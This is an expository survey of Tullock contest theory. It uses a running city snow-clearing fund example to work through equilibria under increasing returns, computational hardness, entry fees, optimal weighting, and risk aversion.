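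Under constant returns, a lower-cost participant is always active if a higher-cost one is, but that no longer holds here. In the example with $R = 2$, suppose three participants with $a = 1$ are active and a fourth has $a = 1.4$, which is equivalent to a cost about 20 per cent lower. The fourth participant's lower threshold is 1.52. The other three already hold 1.63 tickets, so it stays out, although it would have better odds than any one of them if the two competed alone and spent the same amount.

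Cornes and Hartley go further and say that when $r/(r-1)$ is a whole number, that many participants of any one type, even the least efficient, can be the only ones active. This is too strong by their own conditions, under which an outsider stays out only if its efficiency is at most $r$ times that of the active group. With $r = 1.5$, the group can keep out a somewhat more efficient participant, but not one whose cost is more than about 24 per cent lower.

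### Random bids and random entry

When no pure equilibrium exists, participants can still randomise. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, solved the game for two equal players when the exponent is above 2. They restricted bids to whole units, which makes the game finite, so Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium, possibly one in which players randomise. Every bid that a player sometimes makes must earn the same average payoff, and no other bid may earn more. These conditions form a linear programme that a computer can solve.

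In their smallest interesting case, the exponent and the prize are both 3. Each player bids 0 with probability 1/7 and bids 1 or 2 with probability 3/7 each. All three bids earn $3/14$ on average. For instance, a player who bids 2 always wins against a bid of 0, wins 8/9 of the time against 1, and wins half the time against 2. The overall chance of winning is 31/42, which is worth about 2.21, and subtracting the bid of 2 leaves $3/14$.

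The first-order condition would have both players bid 2.25, for a total of 150 per cent of the prize. In the random equilibrium, they spend 86 per cent of it on average. In 18 per cent of contests, both bid 2 and so spend 4 in total on a prize of 3. They can't overspend on average, because each can avoid any loss by bidding nothing.

Baye and colleagues also prove that in a symmetric equilibrium, the players together spend on average at least $1 - 2/Q$ of a prize worth $Q$ bidding units. With 80 units, as in an early laboratory experiment with an exponent of 3, that is 97.5 per cent. As the units become finer, average spending approaches the entire prize. An equilibrium still exists when bids can be any amount, and *On the uniqueness of the mixed equilibrium in the Tullock contest* (2024) shows that it is unique with two players.

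Unequal costs can remove the pure equilibrium at exponents below 2 as well. For that range, Ewerhart (2017), in *Revenue ranking of optimally biased contests*, proves that two players have a unique equilibrium. For Firms 1 and 2 at an exponent of 1.5, it is as follows. Firm 1 always spends about 23.8. Firm 2 enters 79 per cent of the time, spends 30 when it does, and gets a third of the fund. It breaks even whether it enters or not, so it is willing to randomise. Firm 1 would spend more if Firm 2 always entered, but then Firm 2 would lose money. In general, the weaker participant enters with probability

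$$q = \frac{c_A}{c_B}\,(r-1)^{-1/r},$$

which reaches one exactly where the pure equilibrium comes back. Each firm spends 23.8 on average, compared with 20 at $r = 1$.

In *Crowding-out in Productive and Redistributive Rent-Seeking*, Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2006) let any number of identical players randomise over whether to enter. Anyone who enters must spend a minimum amount, and nobody receives the prize if nobody enters. Without the minimum, a player could enter with a token bid and collect the whole prize whenever the others stayed out.

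Suppose two equal firms compete for the fund of 90 with an exponent of 3, and the city requires entrants to spend at least 24. Each firm enters with probability 0.8 and spends 54 if it does. The firms break even on average, so their average total spending equals the average prize paid out, 86.4. Neither firm enters in 4 per cent of cases, so an average of 3.6 goes unclaimed.

When players randomise over entry, more players or a higher exponent lead each player to enter less often, and total spending can fall. Whether this benefits society depends on the prize. If nobody lobbies for a subsidy, society saves the lobbyists' time, but if nobody searches for a new drug, the drug goes undiscovered. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues count that loss too. Expected spending plus the expected loss from an unclaimed prize then equals the full value of the prize, however many players there are.

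### How hard it is to find out

A pure equilibrium always exists when the exponents are at most one, and one can find it by trial and error. In a large contest with higher exponents, one has to determine whether a pure equilibrium exists, which would also mean finding the right group of active participants, and thirty participants can form about a billion groups.

He and his colleagues allow every participant to have a different exponent and show that only some participants cause difficulty. The total alone determines whether a participant with an exponent of at most 1 is active. A participant with an exponent above 2 needs more than half the prize, so at most one such participant can be active. If only a few participants have exponents between 1 and 2, a computer can try every combination of which ones are active. With ten such participants, there are 1,024 combinations, even in a contest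 of a thousand. For each combination, the computer checks whether some total between the thresholds makes the shares add up to 1.

When there are many, deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-complete, meaning it belongs to a large class of equally hard problems for which no known method stays fast as the problem grows. The proof by He and colleagues converts a known member of this class, the subset-sum problem, into a contest. The subset-sum problem is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target.

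With the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 and a target of 14, each number becomes a participant whose exponent makes its minimum share equal to the number divided by 14. The participant for 7 has a minimum share of $1/2$ and an exponent of 2, and the participant for 3 has a minimum share of $3/14$ and an exponent of $14/11$. Their efficiencies are set so that each participant's upper threshold is a total of 14. At that total, each participant has either its minimum share or nothing, so the active participants' shares add up to one only if their numbers add up to 14.

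Adding a participant with a lower threshold of 14 and a minimum share of $11/14$ rules out all other totals. If the total is below 14, this participant must be active. Its share alone is less than one, but adding anyone else's share takes the sum above one. If the total is above 14, everyone else drops out, and one participant's share is again less than one. So any equilibrium must have a total of 14. One exists here because $3 + 5 + 6 = 14$. With a target of 17, no selection adds up to the target, so the contest has no pure equilibrium.

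He and his colleagues describe this as a contest in which every exponent is between 1 and 2. The extra participant's exponent is $14/3$, but this doesn't affect the result. Their account of where the difficulty begins is more doubtful. They say the problem becomes hard once the number of participants with exponents between 1 and 2 grows faster than the logarithm of the total number, and argue that one can pad any hard contest with negligible participants. But a contest with thirty participants in that range would need about a billion negligible ones before thirty was only the logarithm of the total, and a contest that large can't be built quickly from the original problem. The proof works if the number in that range is at least, say, the square root of the total. It leaves the cases between the logarithm and the square root unsettled.

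For hard cases He and colleagues offer an approximation. They require the shares to add up to one only within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and proceed in four steps:

1. Use trial and error for totals so low that everybody must be active, or so high that only participants with exponents of at most one can be.
2. In the range between, lay out a grid of closely spaced totals, and add every participant's two thresholds to it.
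3. At each total on the grid, add up the shares of those who must be active, then look for a selection of the undecided that brings the sum close enough to one. The method builds a list of the sums that selections can reach and discards any that nearly duplicates another, which keeps the list short.
4. Check that in each solution nobody could gain more than a small amount by changing their spending.

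The running time grows roughly as $n^4/\varepsilon^2$, where $n$ is the number of participants and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. The method is guaranteed to find an approximate equilibrium if an exact one exists. It also requires every exponent $r$ above one to be bounded away from one, because an error in the shares causes an error in payoffs that grows as $1/(r-1)$.

An approximate answer doesn't prove that an exact equilibrium exists. In the contest with a target of 17, the numbers 3, 6 and 7 add up to 16, so the shares sum to $16/17$, which a tolerance of 6 per cent would accept. He and colleagues prove that no method can make such tolerances tiny with little extra computation, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. Their tests on a contest with ten participants also found many approximate equilibria. At totals close to 39.8, the active pair changed from participants 1 and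 8 to participants 4 and 7.

### A fixed fee to enter

A fixed cost of taking part causes similar problems even under plain proportional sharing. If each firm must pay a fee before clearing any snow, its average cost per tonne falls as it clears more, which is another form of increasing returns.

Suppose three snow firms, each with a cost of 1 a tonne, compete for the fund of 90, and the city charges a fee of 12. If all three enter, each earns $90/9 = 10$ before the fee and loses 2. If two enter, each clears 22.5 tonnes, earns 22.5 before the fee and keeps 10.5. The third firm then faces 45 tonnes. Its best response would be to clear about 18.6 tonnes and earn $(\sqrt{90} - \sqrt{45})^2$, or about 7.7, which doesn't cover the fee. So there are three equilibria, one for each pair of firms that can enter while the third stays out.

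Other fees give other outcomes:

| Fee | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 7.7 | All three firms enter |
| 7.7 to 10 | All three enter, or any two |
| 10 to 22.5 | Any two enter |
| 22.5 to 60 | None |

A fee between 7.7 and 10 is low enough for three firms to make a profit together, but high enough for two to keep the third out. Above 22.5, even two firms lose money, and one firm alone has no best response. (Above 60, the outcome depends on what happens to the fund when nobody enters.)

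Under constant returns, a firm with share $\sigma$ earns $R\sigma^2$ before paying the fee $F$, so an active firm needs a share of at least $\sqrt{F/R}$. This minimum works like the minimum share of $1 - 1/r$ under increasing returns. With a fee of 12, the minimum is about 37 per cent, so at most two firms can be active, whatever their costs.

A higher-cost firm can again keep out a lower-cost one. Suppose the costs are 1, 1 and 1.2, and that the higher-cost firm and one of the lower-cost firms have already entered. Together they clear about 40.9 tonnes, and the higher-cost firm earns 6.6 after the fee. The other lower-cost firm could earn at most 9.6 before the fee, which is less than the fee, so it stays out. Without the fee, all three would take part.

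## Total contributions, chosen weights and efficiency

The city chose the rule for dividing its snow fund and could have chosen another. It could count some firms' tonnes more heavily than others', bar a firm from competing, or stop using proportional shares. The best rule depends on the city's goal, which may be to get as much snow cleared as possible for its 90. Designers of other contests may care more about who gets the prize, for example when the prize is network capacity that some users need more than others.

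### Five conditions behind the formula

The theorem in *Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) is the usual defence of the Tullock formula in contests where nobody designed the rule, but it also gives a designer a reason to choose the formula. Only shares proportional to $x_i^r$ meet all five of the theorem's conditions. Each rule in the last column of the table below breaks one condition and meets the other four.

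| Condition | Meaning for the snow fund | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Full division | The city pays out the whole fund, and every firm that clears snow gets some of it | The city keeps back a tenth |
| Effort counts | Another tonne raises a firm's share and lowers the others' | Every firm gets an equal amount |
| Anonymity | If two firms swap tonnages, they swap shares | Firm 3's tonnes count double |
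| Consistency | If one firm withdraws, the others' shares keep the same ratios | Half the fund follows tonnage, and the firms split the other half equally |
| Units don't matter | Tonnes and kilograms give the same shares | Each firm gets credit for one free tonne |

Consistency is the key condition because it makes the ratio of two firms' shares depend only on the tonnage those two firms clear. One can therefore fix Firm 1's tonnage and define another firm's number of lottery tickets, $f(x)$, as the ratio of its share to Firm 1's. Each firm's share is then its tickets divided by the total number of tickets.

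The last condition determines the shape of $f$. If doubling every tonnage leaves the shares unchanged, doubling must multiply a firm's tickets by the same factor whether it started with one tonne or ten. Only power functions, $x^r$, have this property.

The extension by Riis and Clark (1997), also called *Contest success functions*, drops anonymity, so tickets become $a_ix_i^r$, with a separate weight for each participant but the same exponent for all. A paper by He and colleagues cites these theorems in support of a formula in which exponents differ too, but that formula breaks the condition about units. If two participants have equal weights and exponents of 1 and 2, they get equal shares when each contributes one unit, but a third and two-thirds when each contributes two.

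Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, points out that the proofs need at least three participants. If there are only two and one withdraws, no contest remains, so consistency imposes no restriction. The city could then divide half the fund by tonnage and half equally without violating any of the conditions.

The five conditions also leave the exponent open. Yu adds a condition that settles it: moving contributions from one participant to another must not affect anybody else's share. If Firm 1 reports some of its tonnes under Firm 2's name, Firm 3 should still receive the same amount. Together with the other conditions this gives an exponent of 1, and it rules out weights as well, because a tonne that moves to a firm with a larger weight dilutes everyone else's share. (Similar arguments apply to the way Bitcoin rewards its miners.)

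A city that chooses weights therefore gives up this protection. If Firm 2's tonnes count double, Firm 1 has a reason to register its snow under Firm 2's name and split the gain with it.

### Two participants

Suppose the city accepts that risk and wants the most snow cleared for its money. The relevant total is now the tonnes the firms clear, $\sum x_i$, which differs from the weighted total $Y$ when the firms have different weights.

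An active participant spends $R\sigma_i(1-\sigma_i)$ whatever the weights, so it contributes that amount divided by its unit cost. With two participants, $1-\sigma_1$ is $\sigma_2$, and the total is

$$x_1 + x_2 = R\,\sigma_1\sigma_2\left(\frac{1}{c_1}+\frac{1}{c_2}\right).$$

The weights matter here only through the product of the shares, $\sigma_1\sigma_2$, which is largest when both shares are one-half. The shares are equal when the effective costs are equal, so the best weights satisfy $w_2/w_1 = c_2/c_1$, which exactly offsets the cost difference.

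If only Firms 1 and 2 compete, with costs of 1 and 2, the city should count each of Firm 2's tonnes double. Firm 1 then clears 22.5 tonnes instead of 20, and Firm 2 clears 11.25 instead of 10. The total rises from 30 to 33.75 at no extra cost to the city. Firm 1's profit falls from 40 to 22.5, while Firm 2's rises from 10 to 22.5.

The weaker firm contributes more because it now wins more of the fund for its tonnes, and the stronger firm has to work harder to keep its share. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya report in *Contest Functions* that Kofi Nti showed in 2004 that this weighted version of proportional sharing gives the highest total for two unequal participants of any rule that converts effort into tickets with constant or diminishing returns.

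The city can raise the total with only a rough idea of the firms' costs. If it thinks Firm 2's cost is 3 rather than 2 and counts that firm's tonnes triple, Firm 1's share falls to 40 per cent and the total is 32.4 tonnes, still more than the 30 without weights.

A larger problem arises if the city updates the weights whenever costs change. Each firm then receives half the fund, spends 22.5 and keeps 22.5 whatever its cost per tonne, so Firm 2 would gain nothing by buying a better plough.

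Designers sometimes help the weaker side with a headstart instead, crediting it with contributions it never made. This doesn't work well if the aim is a high total. Suppose the city credits Firm 2 with 3 free tonnes. The first-order conditions depend only on the shares and the total, so the city still counts 30 tonnes, 20 for Firm 1 and 10 for Firm 2. But Firm 2 now clears only 7 of its 10 tonnes, because the free tonnes replace 3 that it would have cleared itself.

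Some designers are not allowed to favour a particular player. Fan and colleagues study how much a designer loses by treating players equally when two players meet in several separate contests and the prize depends on how many each wins. If the designer can treat the players differently, an optimal rule gives the weaker player a headstart in wins, which may be zero, and awards the prize to whoever has the higher count. If the designer must treat them equally, an optimal rule awards the whole prize to a player who wins by a large enough margin and otherwise splits it equally.

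With an odd number of contests, equal treatment does not reduce effort as long as one player's unit cost is at most about 7.4 times the other's. Above that ratio some effort is lost, and the percentage lost never shrinks as the ratio rises. This result covers only exponents of at most $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of contests. With three contests, this limit means that a player who spends twice as much as the rival on one of them wins it at most 56 per cent of the time.

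### Three or more participants

With more participants, the total is

$$\sum_i x_i = R\sum_i \frac{\sigma_i(1-\sigma_i)}{c_i}.$$

Increasing participant $i$'s share $\sigma_i$ of the prize changes total contributions at the rate $R(1-2\sigma_i)/c_i$. With two participants at one-half each, this rate is zero for both. With three equal shares, it is positive for all of them and highest for the participant with the lowest cost. Equal shares are therefore not optimal with three participants, because the designer can raise the total by shifting some of the prize to the one with the lowest cost.

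The best shares make the rate equal for all active participants. If there are $m$ of them and their unit costs add up to $C$, this gives

$$\sigma_i = \frac12\left(1 - (m-2)\frac{c_i}{C}\right).$$

To produce these shares, the designer makes each weight proportional to $c_i/\bigl(1+(m-2)c_i/C\bigr)$. Participants with higher costs still get larger weights, but not large enough to cancel their disadvantage.

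For the three snow firms, $m$ is 3 and $C$ is 7:

| Weights for Firms 1, 2 and 3 | Tonnes cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 20, 10, 0 | 30 |
| 1, 2, and Firm 3 barred | 22.5, 11.25, 0 | 33.75 |
| 1, 2, 4 (full levelling) | 20, 10, 5 | 35 |
| 1, 1.78, 2.91 (best) | 22.0, 10.3, 3.8 | 36.2 |

Under the best weights the shares are 43, 36 and 21 per cent. Firm 3, which stays out when all tonnes count equally, now takes part.

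*Effort Maximization in Asymmetric N-Person Contest Games* (Franke, Kanzow and colleagues, 2009) derived these weights and proved that with three or more participants, at least three are active at the optimum. This is because when only two participants are active, each has half the prize, and taking a small share from them barely reduces contributions. Giving that share to a third participant adds contributions at the rate $R/c_3$, which is positive however high the third participant's cost.

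When three participants are active, reducing their shares to include a fourth lowers their contributions, so adding the fourth may not raise the total. Franke and colleagues find the best group with an algorithm that computes the total for every group whose members would all have positive shares under the formula, then picks the group with the highest total. The algorithm can skip any group contained in a larger eligible group, since the larger group always gives a higher total. With 25 participants, there are still about 33 million groups to consider.

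In all their tests, a much simpler rule selected the best group: a participant stays out if its cost is at least $C/(m-2)$. They left this as a conjecture, but it follows from the formula for the total in terms of shares. Each term $\sigma_i(1-\sigma_i)/c_i$ is concave, so the total has a single peak. At the peak, the total changes with each active participant's share at the same rate, $R(m-2)/C$. Giving an inactive participant a small share adds contributions at the rate $R/c_i$, so that participant should stay out exactly when $R/c_i \le R(m-2)/C$. The journal version, *Effort maximization in asymmetric contest games with heterogeneous contestants* (2013), gives the solution in closed form.

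One of their examples has seven participants with costs of 1 to 7. The best weights activate the first four, whose costs add up to 10, so the limit is $10/2 = 5$. With a prize of 90, the total is 37.9. If the designer levelled all seven instead, each would have a seventh of the prize, so much of it would go to participants who contribute little for each unit of money they spend. The total would be only 28.6, less than the 30 that two participants contribute without any weights.

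If the designer instead wants to maximize participants' total spending, it is optimal to level everyone fully. Total spending is $R(1-\sum\sigma_i^2)$, which is highest when all shares are equal. With full levelling, the three snow firms spend 60 in total instead of 57.9, but clear 35 tonnes instead of 36.2.

### Barring the strongest participant

Barring the strongest participant is a simpler way to level a contest, and it can raise total spending when the highest bidder takes the whole prize. Suppose three lobbyists value a politician's favour at 90, 45 and 45. Only two compete, and as in Hillman and Long's example, they spend 33.75 in total on average. If the politician refuses to deal with the first lobbyist, the other two compete as equals and spend 45 on average.

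Michael Baye, Dan Kovenock and Casper de Vries discovered this effect in 1993 and called it the exclusion principle. Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, proved that it does not carry over to Tullock's lottery. In the lottery, the same three lobbyists spend 36 in total, and the other two spend 22.5 if the first is excluded.

The reason is visible in the formula for the total under equal weights,

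$$Y = \frac{R\,(m-1)}{\sum_{\text{active}} k_i}.$$

Removing the strongest participant lowers total contributions. It shrinks the numerator of $(m-1)/\sum k_i$ by the proportion $1/(m-1)$ and the denominator by the proportion $k_1/\sum k_i$, where $k_1$ is the lowest cost. The second proportion is smaller because $k_1$ is below the cut-off cost $\sum k_i/(m-1)$. Participants who previously stayed out may then enter, but their costs are at or above the old cut-off, so they can't make up the loss. If the city barred Firm 1, Firm 3 would enter and the tonnage would drop from 30 to 15.

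The argument works for any active participant, so removing one always lowers the total under equal weights. Fang also shows that a cap on spending does not raise the total in the lottery, although it can when the highest bidder wins.

Fang's comparison also gives a designer a reason to prefer the lottery when participants' valuations are very unequal. If two lobbyists value a favour at 90 and 5, the lottery raises 4.7, while a contest that the highest bidder wins raises 2.6 on average, because the weaker lobbyist usually bids nothing. It follows from the formulas for the two totals that the lottery raises more whenever the lower valuation is below about 41 per cent of the higher one.

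A designer with complete freedom could do much better than either. Jia and colleagues report Nti's finding that the best rule for two unequal participants awards the prize to the highest bidder, provided the bid is at least the stronger participant's valuation. In the snow fund, this amounts to offering the whole 90 for clearing 90 tonnes, at which Firm 1 would just break even. But if the city has slightly underestimated Firm 1's cost, and it is really 1.01 a tonne, nobody clears anything. The proportional rule raises far less, but a small error like this would not reduce the total to zero.

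### Who ends up with the prize

Frank Kelly proposed a proportional rule in 1997 for sharing the capacity of a network link. Each user chooses a payment and receives capacity in proportion to it, so everyone pays the same price per unit, equal to total payments divided by capacity. The aim is to give capacity to the users who value it most. The payments are not wasted, because they only transfer money from users to the network's owner.

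If every user is too small to affect the price, the allocation rule maximizes total value. Each user buys capacity until another unit is worth no more than its price. The last unit is then worth the same to everyone, so moving capacity between users can't raise the total.

A large user takes into account that paying more raises the price of all the capacity it buys. A user with a share $\sigma$ of the link stops buying when another unit is worth $1/(1-\sigma)$ times the price. A user with half the link therefore stops when another unit is worth twice its price, and the capacity it gives up goes to users who value it less.

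Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that the equilibrium achieves at least three-quarters of the highest possible total value, provided that each additional unit of capacity is worth no more to a user than the one before.

The proof first reduces the problem to users whose value is proportional to their share. Given any equilibrium, it replaces each user's value curve with the straight line through the origin that has the curve's slope at the user's equilibrium share. The equilibrium stays the same because only the slope enters the first-order condition. Since the original curves bend downwards, the replacement cannot raise the fraction of the possible value that the equilibrium achieves, so the worst case can be found among straight lines.

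With straight lines this is a Tullock contest in which user $i$ values the whole link at $v_i$ and payments have a unit cost of 1. Let the highest valuation be 1, so the best possible total value is also 1, and consider one user with this valuation against many with valuation $v$. Competition among the many pushes total payments up to almost $v$. The first user's share is then $1 - v$, and the others together hold the remaining fraction $v$, which is worth $v$ per unit to them. The total value is

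$$(1-v)\cdot 1 + v\cdot v = 1 - v + v^2 ,$$

which is lowest at $v = 1/2$, where it equals $3/4$.

No other set of valuations gives a less efficient outcome. If total payments are $Y$, the user with the highest valuation has a share of $1-Y$. Everyone else who is active has a valuation above $Y$, so the remaining share $Y$ of the link is worth at least $Y^2$. The total value is therefore at least $1-Y+Y^2$, which is never below $3/4$.

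With only a few rivals the loss is smaller. Suppose the strongest user values the link at 90 and each rival values it at 45:

| Rivals | Strongest user's share | Total value | Fraction of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 75 | 83% |
| 2 | 60% | 72 | 80% |
| 10 | 52% | 68.6 | 76% |
| Very many | 50% | 67.5 | 75% |

The guarantee doesn't cover weighted contests. If a designer levels a contest between two participants to raise contributions, each gets half the prize, and the total value can be little more than half of the best possible. In the example with one rival, levelling raises payments from 30 to 33.75 but cuts the value from 75 to 67.5.

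It also leaves out whatever participants use up while competing, which is nothing for payments to a network but a further loss in lobbying.

### Buying from several suppliers

A buyer can also use the inefficiency deliberately. Garimidi and colleagues consider blockchain services that outsource heavy computing work. Giving all the work to the cheapest supplier minimises production costs, but it leaves the buyer exposed if that supplier fails and may drive out competitors who would otherwise keep prices down. Their Tullock procurement contest spreads the work among suppliers, who bid for shares of both the work and a budget $B$.

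Each supplier's valuation is $B$ minus its production cost, so the three-quarters theorem applies directly. It implies that at equilibrium the total cost of production is at most

$$\frac{B + 3c_{\min}}{4},$$

where $c_{\min}$ is the lowest supplier's cost. Garimidi and colleagues state this as a ratio. If $\gamma$ is the budget divided by the lowest cost, production costs at most $(\gamma+3)/4$ times as much as it would if the cheapest supplier did everything. They also prove that as the budget grows, each of the $n$ suppliers' shares approaches $1/n$.

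The budget thus acts as a dial between low cost and an even spread. For two suppliers with costs of 1 and 5, the equilibrium is as follows:

| Budget | Cheaper supplier's share | Production cost | Upper bound | Buyer's net payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 1.67 | 2.25 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 64% | 2.43 | 3.25 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 56% | 2.76 | 5.75 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 51% | 2.96 | 25.75 | 51.5 |

The bound is informative only for small budgets. With a budget of 100, the bound on cost is 25.75, but two suppliers with costs of 1 and 5 could never spend more than 5 on production. The bound is exact in the worst case, when one low-cost supplier faces very many suppliers whose cost is halfway between its cost and the budget.

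The last column, the budget minus the bids, matters more to the buyer. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 moves only another 13 per cent of the work to the second supplier, yet the buyer pays more than seven times as much. Most of that money becomes profit for the suppliers.

A supplier can also lose money if a rival bids unexpectedly high. In the contest with a budget of 10, the cheaper supplier bids about 2.1 in equilibrium, and it would lose about 1.2 if the other supplier bid 20 by mistake. Garimidi and colleagues therefore study an alternative in which lower bids win more of the work and each supplier receives its own bid for the part it does. A supplier that bids at least its cost can't lose money. With 16 suppliers, none of them more than twice as expensive as the cheapest, and an exponent of 4, production costs at most 40 per cent more than the minimum. But a supplier can win extra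 work in this alternative by bidding under several names, which would not help it in the Tullock contest.

### Choosing what the prize is worth

Choosing weights requires control over the contest's rule. In the model by Díaz-García and colleagues, a coordinator controls only what the prize is worth to its own subordinates, and wants them to win the largest possible combined share. It decides how much each subordinate receives per unit of contribution but passes on everything they win, so it can raise one subordinate's valuation only by lowering another's.

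The optimal valuations are proportional to the square root of each subordinate's cost. A subordinate with a higher cost therefore gets a higher valuation, but not one high enough to cancel its disadvantage. This holds for any number of subordinates, so the coordinator has only two unknowns to solve for, regardless of how many subordinates it has.

Suppose two subordinates have unit costs of 3 and 10, an outsider has a cost of 9, and the prize is worth the same to the coordinator and the outsider. If the coordinator leaves the subordinates' valuations equal to its own, they win 82 per cent of the prize. Setting their valuations to the optimal levels, 0.79 and 1.44 times the prize's true value, raises the subordinates' share to 91 per cent.

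The coordinator can sometimes force the outsider out. If the coordinator leaves valuations unadjusted, the outsider withdraws only if its cost is at least the sum of the subordinates' costs. With the best valuations, it withdraws if its cost is at least twice the square root of the product of those costs. For example, subordinates with costs of 2 and 10 could drive out an outsider with a cost of 9, although their costs add up to 12.

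The coordinator's objective does not include its subordinates' spending. In the example with costs of 3 and 10, that spending rises from 28 to 49 per cent of the prize's value, for a gain of 9 percentage points in share. A coordinator that had to cover its subordinates' costs would do better not to change their valuations.

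## Shared prizes and lottery prizes: risk attitudes and laboratory evidence

Besides choosing weights, the city has to decide whether to divide the fund or raffle it. The choice doesn't matter to risk-neutral firms with ordinary costs, but it does matter to participants who dislike risk or value the second half of a prize less than the first. In laboratory experiments, it can matter even when the predicted contributions are the same.

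Long and Vousden (1987), in *Risk-Averse Rent Seeking with Shared Rents*, modelled risk-averse lobbyists who want a share of something divisible, such as licences to import goods under a quota. They found that sufficiently risk-averse lobbyists each lobby less when the rent is larger, and that risk and risk aversion keep total spending below the value of the rent in the long run. In their model, a lobbyist's share depends on both effort and chance. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2018) point out in *Rent-seeking incentives in share contests* that nothing in the model makes the shares add up to the whole rent, so it isn't a Tullock contest. *Risky Rents*, by Guigou, Lovat and Treich (2017), presents a related model in which participants divide a prize of uncertain size and generally contribute less when they are more risk averse or the prize is riskier.

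When the city divides a known fund by Tullock's formula, contributions alone determine what each firm gets. Let $u(z, x)$ be a participant's satisfaction with prize money $z$ after contributing $x$. The two payoffs are

$$\text{divided: } u(\sigma R,\, x), \qquad \text{raffled: } \sigma\,u(R, x) + (1-\sigma)\,u(0, x).$$

These coincide when $u$ is prize money minus a cost, $z - c(x)$. Dickson and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, where a participant cares only about money after costs but dislikes risk. If the city divides the fund, such a participant faces no gamble, so it maximises its net money exactly as a risk-neutral one would. Its dislike of risk affects its behaviour only in the raffle.

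### Risk aversion in a raffle

Konrad and Schlesinger (1997), in *Risk Aversion in Rent-Seeking and Rent-Augmenting Games*, found that risk aversion can raise or lower spending in a raffle. Another ticket costs money whether or not it wins, but it also changes the odds. Buying one makes the outcome more uncertain for a participant with a small chance of winning and less uncertain for one who will probably win.

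The case of two equal participants can be worked out exactly. Let each have wealth $W$, a unit cost of 1 and satisfaction $v$ from its final wealth. Each has an even chance of winning, so the first-order condition is

$$\frac{v(W+R-x) - v(W-x)}{4x} = \frac{v'(W+R-x) + v'(W-x)}{2}.$$

With two equal players, a risk-neutral participant spends $R/4$. A risk-averse one spends $R/4$ multiplied by a ratio, which is the average marginal utility of money (the value of an extra unit) over the range between losing and winning, divided by the mean of its values at the two ends. If marginal utility falls in a straight line as wealth rises, the ratio is one and risk aversion has no effect on spending. If it falls steeply at first and then more slowly, which economists call prudence, the ratio is below one. Treich (2009), in *Risk-Aversion and Prudence in Rent-Seeking Games*, proves that with two equal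 players, prudence is necessary and sufficient for risk aversion to reduce spending. With more equal players, it is still sufficient.

The reduction in spending from risk aversion can be small. Suppose two participants compete for a prize of 90, each starts with wealth of 180, and satisfaction is the logarithm of wealth. Each then spends 21.8, compared with 22.5 if both were risk-neutral.

Risk aversion has a larger effect on who takes part. A participant's first unit now has to compensate for its cost in satisfaction, so it stays out when

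$$S \ge \frac{v(W+R) - v(W)}{k\,v'(W)} .$$

With logarithmic satisfaction and a wealth of 180, the right side is $73/k$, compared with $90/k$ under risk neutrality, so Firm 2 would drop out when its rivals cleared 36.5 tonnes instead of 45. In a large raffle among equal participants of this kind, total spending approaches 81 per cent of the prize rather than all of it. If participants differ, *Risk aversion in symmetric and asymmetric contests* (Cornes and Hartley, 2008) shows that competition in a large contest drives out the more risk-averse, so spending depends on the least risk-averse.

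Risk aversion can also produce several equilibria. Cornes and Hartley give an example with ten identical participants. If the example is rescaled to a prize of 90 and a unit cost of 1, each participant's satisfaction from a gain of $c$ is $c - 0.005c^2$. In one equilibrium all ten spend about 5.1. In others, any three spend about 16.5 each and the remaining seven spend nothing.

The cause resembles increasing returns. An extra unit of money is worth 1 to somebody who has gained nothing, but only 0.1 to somebody who has gained 90. A participant who is more likely to win is therefore more likely to pay for its tickets when an extra unit is worth less to it. On average, spending one unit reduces satisfaction by 0.96 for a participant with a one in ten chance of winning and by 0.87 for one with a one in three chance.

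People with this satisfaction curve become more averse to a gamble of a given size as they get richer, which is the opposite of what one would expect. Cornes and Hartley suspected that ruling this out would restore uniqueness. Yamazaki (2009), in *The uniqueness of pure-strategy Nash equilibrium*, proved that there is exactly one pure equilibrium if nobody's aversion to a fixed gamble rises with wealth, even when participants differ in their risk attitudes and in how their spending turns into tickets. Yamazaki's proof uses share functions, and *On the Existence and uniqueness of Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibrium in Rent-Seeking Games* (2010) proves the same theorem using best replies.

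Cornes and Hartley also give a condition that allows risk aversion to rise with wealth. The equilibrium is unique if, at any level of spending, an extra unit of money is worth at most twice as much to a participant when it loses as when it wins. This always holds when the prize is small enough, and with logarithmic utility it holds when the prize is at most half the participant's wealth.

### Valuing half a prize at more than half

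Some participants value a prize non-linearly but bear costs separate from the prize money, such as hours of lobbying. For them, sharing the prize differs from awarding it by lottery, even if they are not averse to risk in their net money.

Suppose each snow firm values prize money $z$ at $\sqrt{90z}$. The whole fund is still worth 90, but half of it is worth 64 instead of 45. If the city raffles the fund, a firm either receives 90 or nothing, so this curve has no effect on its average payoff and the equilibrium is the familiar one. If the city divides the fund, the value of an extra tonne depends on how much of the fund the firm already has:

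$$\text{raffled: } v(R)\,\frac{S}{Y^2}, \qquad \text{divided: } v'(\sigma R)\,R\,\frac{S}{Y^2}.$$

For this curve, the terms in front of $S/Y^2$ are 90 in the raffle and $45/\sqrt{\sigma}$ when the city divides the fund. They are equal at a share of one-quarter. A firm with more than a quarter has less reason to add a tonne when the fund is divided, and a firm with less than a quarter has more. With costs of 1, 2 and 4, the equilibria are:

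| | Raffled | Divided |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 20 tonnes | 15.0 tonnes |
| Firm 2 | 10 tonnes | 8.7 tonnes |
| Firm 3 | 0 | 3.5 tonnes |
| Total | 30 tonnes | 27.2 tonnes |

Firm 1 clears a quarter less snow because, when it had two-thirds of the fund, it valued another unit of prize money at only 0.61. Firm 3 now takes part and wins 13 per cent of the fund. No firm with this curve would stay out, because its first unit of prize money is worth so much to it.

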